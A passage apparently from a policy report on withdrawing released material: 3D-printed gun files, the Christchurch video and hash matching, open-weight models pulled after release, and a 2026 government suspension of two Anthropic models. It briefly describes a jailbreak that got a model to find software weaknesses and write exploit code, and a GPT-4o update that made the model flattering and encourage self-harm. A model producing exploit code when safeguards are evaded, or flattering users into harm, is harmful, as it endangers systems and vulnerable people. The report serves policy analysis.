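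The ruling is therefore narrower than either side's reaction suggests. The court did not hold that gun files fall outside the First Amendment, or decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if they fall within it. Wilson told Courthouse News that the company had described the files and that the judges had deliberately evaded the question. The company insists that all code is speech, so it may have preferred a broad ruling to one that depended on the details of particular files.

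### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026. The company and the foundation petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August (No. 26-184). They asked the justices to decide whether the New Jersey court could keep the case, and whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or only with further evidence that the code is expressive.

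On the second question, Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. In *Junger*, the court first accepted that the First Amendment covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and considered its function only when asking whether the government could justify the restriction. A state must therefore defend its law under *Junger* as soon as a publisher shows that the code can communicate ideas to programmers. Krause's test requires the publisher to explain first what the code expresses and to whom, so the state may never have to defend its law.

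New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition, but on 24 September the justices asked it to. They usually request a response when at least one of them wants to look more closely at a petition, though they still reject most of the petitions for which they do so. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. In early December, the Supreme Court's official record of the case, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed no decision on whether to hear it.

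### What the orders changed

Government pressure had the most effect on the publisher. Defense Distributed complied each time, even while it was fighting in court. According to Davis, it posted no new files online for at least three years after the 2013 letter. The pressure was most useful for these unreleased files, because the public had no copies that the government would need to track down.

In July 2018 the company also began blocking visitors whose internet addresses appeared to be in New Jersey or Los Angeles, and two days later it agreed to do the same for Pennsylvania. Such blocks keep out people who make no effort to get around them, but others can disguise their location with widely available software or ask a friend in another state for the file.

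New Jersey's statute added a criminal penalty for distributors whom the state can identify. The penalty matters to a company, and perhaps to a campaigner who posts files under his own name, but it is much less of a threat to an anonymous Pirate Bay user, whom the police would have to find first and who may live in another country.

None of these measures removed the copies people already had. Neither the State Department's letter nor Lasnik's injunction required people who had downloaded the files to delete them, and it is hard to see how an official could have checked. Mega deleted its copy in 2013, but this did not affect the copies on the Pirate Bay. Blackman wrote in 2020 that the files "remain readily available to this day".

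### Safety and censorship

The states argue that limits are worth having even when some copies are beyond reach. New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, said after the Third Circuit's ruling that the company would let anyone get an untraceable gun without a background check, "including felons and domestic abusers". Everytown Law (2026), which supports gun control, made a similar point about age checks. Davis had answered the claim that criminals can easily find guns anyway by saying the world was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms anywhere".

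As with DeCSS, the benefit depends on how many people would not look beyond a well-known website, and nobody seems to have measured that. An impulsive teenager might give up, but someone who knows he would fail a background check has a good reason to keep looking.

The publisher argues that the government is censoring lawful speech because of what other people might do. Blackman compares the designs to blueprints and argues that a state should punish the person who commits a crime. He adds that determined criminals will ignore the restrictions, so the burden falls mainly on law-abiding publishers and readers. Jones noted in her dissent that technical information about many kinds of weapons was already easy to find online.

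The comparison with blueprints fits some files better than others. A blueprint, like the recipe in the DeCSS appeal ruling, has no effect until a person follows it. Davis wrote that the company's files let "virtually anyone with access to a 3D printer" make a gun. The company replies that the files do nothing on their own, and that users still need other software, equipment and judgement. Both descriptions may be accurate, and the judgement needed probably varies from file to file and has fallen as the technology has improved.

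Because so many copies exist, restricting one publisher protects the public less, but it also deprives readers of less information. This weakens both sides' arguments, but it weakens the states' argument more, because American courts do not usually excuse censorship on the grounds that people can find the same words elsewhere.

### How often do people use these files?

In May 2013 Motherboard saw no sign that people were printing the Liberator. Cost may have been one reason, since Memmott mentioned a printer that sold for $8,000. By 2016 about a quarter of the 3D printers on sale cost less than $1,000, according to a research firm's figures reported in The Washington Times (2016). Many more people thus became able to use the files while they remained online.

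There is little evidence that the original files caused harm. Davis did not mention any crime involving a Liberator, and based his ruling on what foreign enemies might do with the designs. Police figures are of limited help because they often combine printed guns with other "ghost guns", which are home-made weapons without serial numbers. Many of these are made from kits or unfinished metal parts, and people were making untraceable rifles that way without any file from Defense Distributed. Even an accurate count of printed guns would not show how many came from the company's designs.

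The single-shot Liberator has probably become less important as other designers have published files for guns that can fire repeatedly. When police arrested a suspect in the December 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson, they said he had a partly 3D-printed pistol with a loaded magazine. The pistol was not a Liberator. Deleting every copy of the 2013 Liberator files would now do little to stop someone who wanted to print a gun. New designs do less to weaken New Jersey's statute, because it covers any digital model that can be used to print a gun, whoever designed it.

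## The Christchurch video: removing a file from the large platforms

The large platforms wanted to remove the video of the Christchurch attack and had software that could recognise copies, whereas many of the people who ran and used file-sharing sites did not want to remove Defense Distributed's gun files. The platforms' campaign is the strongest evidence that companies can partly suppress a file after people have copied it widely.

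On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast almost 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. The company gave its account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). The video had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and no one reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook took it down within minutes of hearing from the police, when it had about 4,000 views.

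Six minutes after the broadcast began, someone uploaded a recording to Mega, the file host that many people had used to download the Liberator. A New Zealand government investigation documented the upload, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished in May 2022. By the end of the day, people had uploaded the full video to dozens of other services.

### The first 24 hours

Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, according to Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*. That is more than 1,000 a minute. It blocked over 1.2 million of them at upload, before any other user could see them. The remaining 300,000 or so appeared on the site, and Facebook deleted them afterwards:

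share that got through = 300,000 / (1,200,000 + 300,000) = 20 per cent

The filter therefore stopped at most about 80 per cent of copies, because the total includes only those that Facebook found. If Facebook missed 100,000 copies, the filter would have stopped 75 per cent.

The share of copies blocked also doesn't measure how much viewing was prevented. Facebook did not say how long the 300,000 copies stayed up or how many people saw them, and a single copy can reach a large audience. One Reddit post with the video had more than a million views before Reddit removed it.

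In *Digital Threat Report*, a study for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights group, Squire used commercial matching software to search more than 20 platforms for the video. The search found 12,246 copies posted on the day of the attack, 43 per cent of them on Twitter (now X). This is far below Facebook's figure for its own site, presumably because the software could not detect private posts or copies that Facebook had already deleted.

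### How hash matching works

Facebook recognised most of the copies by hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. The process has five steps:

1. A moderator identifies a banned video.
2. Software calculates its hash and adds it to a list.
3. When a user uploads a file, the software calculates the hash of that file too.
4. It compares the new hash with those on the list.
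5. If it finds a match, the platform blocks the upload or asks a moderator to check it.

In the simplest version, the two hashes must be identical. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different hash, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images. Exact matching hardly ever flags the wrong file, but it is very easy to evade.

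Platforms therefore also use hashes that change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, and they treat two files as a match if their hashes are close enough. Facebook used its hash of the original video to find visually similar copies. The threshold for a match is a compromise, because a strict one misses edited copies and a loose one blocks harmless videos.

Hash matching could not have stopped the original broadcast, because a hash can only be made from an existing video. Facebook's AI system for detecting violence also missed it. Rosen said the company had too few similar videos to train the system on, and that it would be hard to tell such footage from a live-streamed video game.

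### Why edited copies escaped

Some users altered the video and kept uploading new versions to evade Facebook's detection. The New York Times saw messages from the day after the attack in which members of a group linked to white supremacy discussed how to do this.

Many more people changed the video without meaning to hide it. They filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screen, or posted a shorter clip. Some of them wanted to condemn the attack. Television channels and news sites also showed parts of the footage, which gave viewers more versions to copy. These changes made the picture harder to match, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct variants.

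Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack, which often survives when someone films a screen. But the gunman had played music during the attack, so Squire had to discard over 50,000 matches with unrelated videos that used the same songs.

Links were another gap, because a post that only links to a copy on another site contains no video to match. The platform has to recognise the web address instead.

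### Sharing fingerprints between companies

A user whose upload fails on one platform can try another, so companies share their hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the hash to a common database without sharing the video or any information about the user. Other members can then look for matches on their own sites. Each company applies its own rules, so it does not have to remove the matches it finds.

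Facebook shared its 800 variants through this database. By the end of 2025, 90,772 hashes in it carried the Christchurch label, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The database as a whole holds about six hashes for every distinct item, so these represent fewer than 90,772 different videos, but that is still a large number of hashes for one 17-minute recording.

The system works only where companies choose to use it. Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft, Dropbox and Mega are among those that use the database or are preparing to. X, a founding member, left GIFCT in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on its own safety work.

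### New Zealand's ban on possession

New Zealand went further than the platforms could when its official censor banned the video on 18 March 2019 for promoting extreme violence and terrorism. The Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attack Livestream classification decision* (2019) also mentions the distress to survivors and families, the practical guidance the video gave future attackers, and the fame it brought the gunman. Police and courts could keep copies for their work.

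The ban made it a crime to possess or share the video, so anyone in New Zealand with a copy had to delete it. This made the ban a recall as well as a withdrawal, unlike New Jersey's statute on gun files.

The authorities did not try to punish everyone who had a copy. Apps had played the video automatically to people who did not know what it was, and other people had forwarded it before they had time to think. The chief censor, David Shanks, expected enforcement to focus on people "actively and maliciously involved in spreading this material", according to the Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attacks classification information* (2019).

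In June 2019 a court sentenced Philip Arps to 21 months in prison for sending the video to about 30 people (CNN, 2019). By September, police had charged 35 people (RNZ, *Charges laid in 35 cases over sharing of video*, 2019). Possession alone carries a penalty of up to 10 years in prison or a fine of NZ$50,000. Prosecutions have continued, and in August 2025 a judge convicted a government employee who said he had the videos for work (RNZ, *Government employee found guilty of possessing mosque shooting videos*, 2025).

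It is hard to tell how many people deleted their copies because of the ban. Nobody knows how many people had a copy, so there is no completion rate. The Ministry of Justice's *Official Information Act request* (2025) shows that the courts' computer system does not even record how many people prosecutors have charged over the video.

The ban also has little force abroad. Researchers at the Counter Extremism Project reported 33 links to the footage on a Russian-owned video platform based in Europe. The platform rejected takedown notices for 26 of them, according to Newsroom's *NZ teen arrested with trove of violent sexual and terrorist content* (2024).

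### Where people could still find it

Copies remained on the large platforms for years. Solon (2019) reported in *Six months after Christchurch shootings, videos of attack are still on Facebook* that the video was still on the platform in September 2019. In May 2022 the New York Times found more than 50 clips and links on at least nine platforms and websites in a 24-hour search. One clip had been on Facebook since the day of the attack and had about 7,000 views. Brian Fishman, who had helped lead Facebook's effort to remove the footage, told the newspaper that such videos would "never be scrubbed completely from the internet".

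Five years after the attack, Squire still found dozens of copies on mainstream platforms, many of them unedited. How long they stayed up depended partly on the company. Vimeo removed six within a day of her report, but a few months later she found ten more, which it also removed. X took 17 days to answer reports about 13 videos of Christchurch and two later attacks, then said none broke its rules. It removed 12 of them after she asked for comment. Her software did not cover Telegram or the fringe sites where such videos tend to stay up longest.

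Some later copies differ so much from the original that it is debatable whether they are still the same file. In 2026 Tell MAMA, a British group that records anti-Muslim hatred, reported that an X account had repeatedly posted the footage reworked to look like a video game. X first refused to act, then hid the posts in the United Kingdom only.

New Zealand's official figures suggest that the problem has shrunk. The Department of Internal Affairs found that 54 per cent of the extremist links referred to it in 2023, or roughly 480, concerned Christchurch. The department's *Referrals of terrorist and violent extremist content increased by 10 percent* (2025) puts the share at 38 per cent of 974 links in 2024, or about 370. Its *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026) gives 32 per cent of 656 links in 2025, or about 210. But referrals depend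 on how hard people look, so they do not measure how many copies exist. The 92 per cent removal rate covers all the extremist content that investigators identified, and a removed link may have a replacement elsewhere.

### Child sexual abuse images

Child sexual abuse images persist even though the conditions for suppressing them are more favourable than for any other material. Images that meet Interpol's baseline standard are illegal in all 196 of its member countries, no company or government defends their circulation, and police forces have whole units that look for the people who hold them. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, its shared list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 of its members subscribed to it. Yet the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) records 311,610 confirmed reports that year of pages that contained or linked to such material, 7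 per cent more than in 2024. The increase may partly reflect more searching, and the charity warns that its figures do not measure how common the images are worldwide. But its analysts describe sites that return almost at once under a slightly different address. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that it had already reported 48 per cent of the images and videos in its removal notices to the same provider. Removal seems to work best where hosts cooperate quickly. Only 0.30 per cent of the web addresses that the IWF acted on in 2025 were in the United Kingdom, although some publishers may have moved their material abroad.

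### Fewer casual viewers

The Christchurch campaign made the video much harder to come across on large platforms. The 1.2 million blocked uploads are direct evidence, since each was a failed attempt to post it. The later searches found only dozens of copies, which is consistent with this, although public interest would have faded even without removals. Nobody has measured how much viewing the campaign prevented.

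Preventing accidental viewing was worthwhile in itself, because the video could traumatise people who never meant to watch it. It was also a more realistic aim than keeping the video from everyone. When a review board confirmed the ban in June 2019, Shanks said he hoped most New Zealanders would no longer need to worry about "stumbling across it".

People who wanted the video could still get it, including some of those the authorities worried about most. Squire links Christchurch to later attacks in the United States, Norway and Germany, the first of them six weeks afterwards. According to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack Implications for Online Safety*, the gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 was reportedly inspired by Christchurch and used similar methods. He also copied large parts of the Christchurch gunman's manifesto, so the video may not have been the main influence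 on him. No one can count the further attacks that might have happened if the video had been easier to find.

Several of the conditions that helped in removing the video would not hold for a useful program or AI model. Few people had a good reason to keep the video, and platforms lost little by deleting it. A capable model may have thousands of lawful users, including companies that have built products on it, and a ban on possession would make them all offenders.

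Removing a propaganda video from popular sites helps even if copies survive elsewhere, because much of the harm depends on the size of its audience. Removal does less to contain a dangerous program, since one person running it in private can do the damage.

Hash matching would probably also be less effective for model weights. An edited copy of a video must still look or sound much like the original, so software has something to recognise. A user can change a model's weights by training it further, or round them off to make the file smaller, and still have a working model. An exact hash would no longer match, so a platform would need a looser way to compare the weights or the model's answers.

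## Released model weights that their publishers tried to take back

Unlike the Christchurch video, a capable AI model is useful to many people, and others have generally already copied it by the time its publisher tries to take it back. Since 2023, publishers have tried to withdraw models after a leak, a missed safety test, reports of misuse and pressure from payment companies. Each time, the publisher could delete the files it controlled but needed other hosts, mainly Hugging Face and GitHub, to remove anyone else's copies.

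### LLaMA: a leak from a research programme

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for access under a non-commercial licence. Meta decided on each request separately.

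A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that one person proposed adding a BitTorrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how it had released the model. It had no list of the people who were now downloading the files from one another, only of the researchers it had approved.

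Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. Meta's notice to GitHub (2023) is dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak. It concerned a repository (an online project folder) called llama-dl, which helped people download the models. Other users had made forks, which are copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original. Meta said all or most of the forks infringed its rights too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

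GitHub could remove 403 repositories at once because its system had recorded where they were, but it had no record of copies on people's disks. llama-dl was a tool for downloading the models, so removing the repositories may not have deleted any copies of the weights.

Meta relied on copyright to ask hosts to take down other people's copies of LLaMA, since its licence did not let them publish the model. It is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights, because a computer sets the numbers during training and no person writes them. GitHub complied with Meta's takedown notice anyway, but no host could remove the copies that people shared over BitTorrent.

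In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API, which would have kept the weights on Meta's servers.

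The letter mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. People had been using Alpaca through a website, so closing the website ended the service, but nobody could withdraw LLaMA's released weights that way.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought LLaMA had ended up in the worst position of all. He told CyberScoop that it was still relatively closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". A partial withdrawal can easily have this effect, because a university will usually respect a licence but someone planning a fraud has no reason to.

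The senators feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud and malware. Three months after the leak, though, their main example of actual use was a project that generated profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leaked files are also much less important now, because Meta has since released better Llama models with open weights.

### WizardLM-2: a few hours online

A Microsoft team called WizardLM released its WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024. The team made the largest, which had 141 billion parameters, by further training a model from Mistral AI. Within hours, Microsoft deleted the announcement and removed the files from GitHub and Hugging Face.

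WizardLM apologised to users and said it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive text. The team had not released a model for months and said it was unfamiliar with the new process. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again, but there is no sign that it did.

Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to the same two platforms, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* also reported links to the model on Reddit and on the team's own Discord channel.

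People had reason to copy the model because it was free and the team's own tests rated it only slightly below a version of GPT-4, then one of the best models available. Trying to withdraw it also made more people want it, as had happened with DeCSS. OctoAI, a company that ran AI models for its customers, described Reddit users "clamoring for the model they presumed was toxic".

The re-uploads were lawful. alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a copy on Hugging Face, keeps Microsoft's original description, which lists the licence as Apache 2.0. This licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files, even for profit, if they pass on the licence and keep certain notices. The permission is irrevocable for anyone who follows the terms. Microsoft could stop offering the model, but it could not make the copyright claim that Meta had made over LLaMA. Hugging Face and GitHub could still have removed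 the copies voluntarily, though the licence gave them no reason to.

OctoAI put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as Microsoft released it, and kept it there after Microsoft withdrew it. It then arranged for another company, Vijil, to test the model for toxicity. Vijil used 9,900 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke insults, threats, sexual content and other toxic text. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.33 per cent across nine tests, compared with 89.46 per cent for the Mistral model it was based on.

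OctoAI reported a score of 92.93 for a third model, an older one from Mistral, but that model's nine results average about 98.5. WizardLM-2 was therefore probably about as clean as the older model. WizardLM-2 failed two of the 50 prompts designed as attacks, while the other two models failed none.

OctoAI was offering WizardLM-2 to customers, so it stood to benefit from a good result, and Microsoft's own test may have been different. But if Vijil's results are roughly right, the failed withdrawal probably caused little of the harm that toxicity testing is supposed to prevent. Microsoft withdrew the model because it did not know whether the model was safe, and copies spread before anyone found out.

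WizardLM-2 is still easy to get. Alpindale's copy was downloaded 9,808 times in one month of 2026. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models running on other companies' servers, still listed the model under Microsoft's name in the autumn of 2026 (OpenRouter, *WizardLM-2 8x22B*).

### VibeVoice and Mage-Flow

Microsoft has withdrawn open-weight models at least twice since then. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can produce a 90-minute conversation between four speakers. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) does not describe these uses, but warns that people could use such speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation.

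Microsoft also removed the weights of the largest version of VibeVoice. A user had uploaded a copy the day before, according to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of mirrors on Hugging Face that still includes that copy. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution.

Microsoft withdrew only part of the VibeVoice family. It left a smaller version of the speech model on Hugging Face, where Microsoft's page showed about 50,400 recent downloads in July 2026. Someone who wanted to imitate a voice could still get this less capable model from Microsoft, or the largest one from a mirror.

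The other withdrawn release was Mage-Flow, six models that create and edit images, which Microsoft released under the MIT licence on 22 July 2026. Microsoft's *Mage*, the project's description, says the models are for research only and not for use in products. A few days after the release, Microsoft's page showed about 1,160, 933, 517 and 332 downloads for four of the six models, or roughly 2,900 in all. Some people probably downloaded more than one model.

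Microsoft removed Mage-Flow from Hugging Face about a week after its release. Microsoft seems to have given no public reason, so it is unclear whether safety was a factor. A user called M-vdBerg had downloaded one of the models on or around 30 July, before the removal, and re-uploaded it.

M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* describes the copy as unmodified and says it is meant to keep the model available for research. M-vdBerg has no connection with Microsoft and has not tested the model for safety, but offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks. The mirror is unusual because Microsoft could probably have it removed by asking.

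That message would not affect the other copies. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* contains the same models, repackaged for ComfyUI, a program for running image models on a personal computer. ComfyUI's guide includes instructions for downloading these files and an offer to run the models on its cloud service. There is no sign that Comfy-Org made its copies to defeat a withdrawal. Mage-Flow needs about 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a home computer with a high-end graphics card.

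### The models that Civitai banned

In May 2025, Civitai, a website where people share image-generation models, banned models designed to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many of the files were LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a larger image model to produce images of a particular person. Most of them imitated female celebrities, and people used such models to make sexual images of women without their consent.

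Civitai was withdrawing files that its users had made, so it had authority to remove them only from its own website. The payment companies had effective leverage over Civitai because it needed them to collect money from customers, but they had no similar leverage over volunteers who copied the files elsewhere.

The volunteers also had advance warning. Users began organising on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that it would have to change its rules. The company then gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted their models. The Discord group downloaded models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, some in batches with software written for the purpose. Its members described this as archiving. By July 2025 the group had hundreds of members, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had reported more than 5,000 of the models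 on Hugging Face.

Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded at least 50,000 deleted models, so about one in ten had turned up on Hugging Face. This suggests that the ban took most of the models out of easy public reach, at least for a time, although the group was still adding files and many people must have kept private copies.

The re-uploaded files were also harder to find than they had been on Civitai. Their new pages had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The volunteers ran a separate website that listed where each file was. The added difficulty probably kept out some casual users, but a journalist who looked for the files in July 2025 reported that finding them "was not difficult".

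### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions before the story appeared. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week later. Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly ban models that imitate real people. Such models can have legitimate uses. Two of the re-uploaded ones imitated Vladimir Putin, for example, and people might have wanted them for satire. Others had file names that made their sexual purpose plain.

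Transformer, a news site about AI, sent Hugging Face links to every model it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025 Hugging Face had removed some of them. Several stayed up, including a video model whose description referred to an actress's appearance in a film from when she was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the collection, and their accounts still offered many similar models. Its head of communications said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they found.

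Hugging Face might have found many more of the files by matching hashes instead of waiting for reports. Civitai had computed a hash for every model, and the Zurich researchers had the hashes of the deleted ones. Renaming a file does not change its hash, so matching would have found any copy that the volunteers had not altered, although someone would still have had to decide which models broke the rules.

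Distributing the models was also less clearly illegal than sharing the images people made with them. By July 2025 both the United States and the United Kingdom prohibited sharing sexual images without the subject's consent, but Transformer noted that neither had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images. Hugging Face was mostly enforcing its own policy, and could decide how much effort to put into enforcement.

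Hugging Face faced similar criticism a year later over Spaces, small web apps that let users run AI models on its site. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested popular image-editing Spaces by giving them an AI-generated picture of a woman and asking for a topless version. Seven of the top nine produced one. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026), AI Forensics chose the Spaces that were most popular on 25 June 2026, when the EU and the UK were moving to ban apps that "nudify" people.

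On 30 July a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed such tools before they became public. It cited the researchers' finding that nearly 7 per cent of sexual requests involved a minor. In August AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that could automatically find Spaces capable of producing these images, which weakens any argument that checking every Space would be impractical.

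Hugging Face has more control over these apps than over the Civitai files, because shutting down a Space cuts off everyone who uses it. Nobody seems to have published a later count of the Civitai models on Hugging Face, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 remain.

### Does removal still help?

The International AI Safety Report treats the release of weights as irreversible, as does *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which contrasts OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, a hosted model. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because outside evaluators found that it made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for people who had downloaded gpt-oss-120b.

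The withdrawals described here all support that conclusion. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours, but copies still spread, because one person with a complete download can supply everyone else. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It counted 3,471 modified models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per model, and concluded that the copies persist even when a host removes the original.

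The International AI Safety Report also says that removing a model from the main platforms still hinders many casual malicious users. This is plausible, and *Open Technical Problems* accepts that a withdrawal can make a model much less accessible. But past withdrawals are a poor test of this, because those platforms rarely removed all the copies they could have found. For example, Microsoft deleted its own pages for WizardLM-2, but Hugging Face continued to host the same model under the same name, so a casual user had to look only slightly further to find it.

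GitHub's removal of the LLaMA repositories was more thorough, but anyone who could use BitTorrent could get around it. The Civitai ban is better evidence that removal helps, since most of the deleted models had not reappeared on Hugging Face two months later, and those that had were harder to find. But nobody measured whether people made fewer nonconsensual sexual images. Anyone who already had a model could keep using it in private, and each new image could harm the person it showed.

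Hardware is a separate barrier, and it is higher for larger models. WizardLM-2, with 141 billion parameters, needs far more memory than most home computers have, so many people can use it only through a company that runs it for them. Such a company can stop offering the model to all its customers at once. OctoAI and OpenRouter could both have done this, but the licence allowed them to continue offering it, and OctoAI had test results suggesting the model was fairly safe.

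Companies that build products on a model inherit its faults. If Microsoft had found a serious flaw in WizardLM-2, it could have released a new version, but each company using the original would have decided for itself whether to switch.

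## Government orders to withdraw an AI model

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours but could not get it back from the people who had copied it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new AI models. Anthropic had never given its customers the weights, and within hours no customer could use either model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

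Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like part of a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on the Friday. The company had to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

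Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Most users had lost access to it three days after getting it and had been without it for about 19 days.

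### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They worded their requests so that the model identified software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly defended the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the government issued the order reluctantly and as a last resort.

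Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the same technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. More broadly, it argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

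Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in the Amazon report. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. If that is right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model, but Anthropic had an interest in that result. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, which may be true of the safeguards as a whole even if this gap was serious.

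The government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. EFF raised the possibility that the June order was further punishment.

The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier and agreed to give officials earlier access to powerful new models for testing before release. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, the Commerce Secretary's letter lifting the restrictions cited the company's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

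### Why the order worked at once

Anthropic hosted Fable 5's weights on servers it controlled, so it could cut off users without having to find them. It also offered the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, but still only a handful of firms had to act. No customer had a copy to return, so the completion rate was in effect 100 per cent.

The repair was just as easy to deliver. The new classifier applied to every user as soon as access returned. Tesla's software recalls reach cars over the air in a similar way, but no user of the model could decline the update.

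The government's leverage over Anthropic also mattered. The company is based in San Francisco, sells to federal agencies and was preparing to list its shares. It disabled the models on the evening the letter arrived, while saying publicly that the government was wrong.

The order cut off many people whom the government had no reason to worry about. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products could lose service even if all their staff were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that clients search their sales platforms and coding tools for connections to the two models. Cybersecurity experts protested in an open letter, cited by EFF, that the order kept defenders from using the best models to find weaknesses before attackers did. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks the suspension prevented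 or how many weaknesses went unfixed because of it.

### Was using Fable 5 an export?

The government relied on export law, as it had with the Liberator files in 2013. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a particular company to get a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced computer chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

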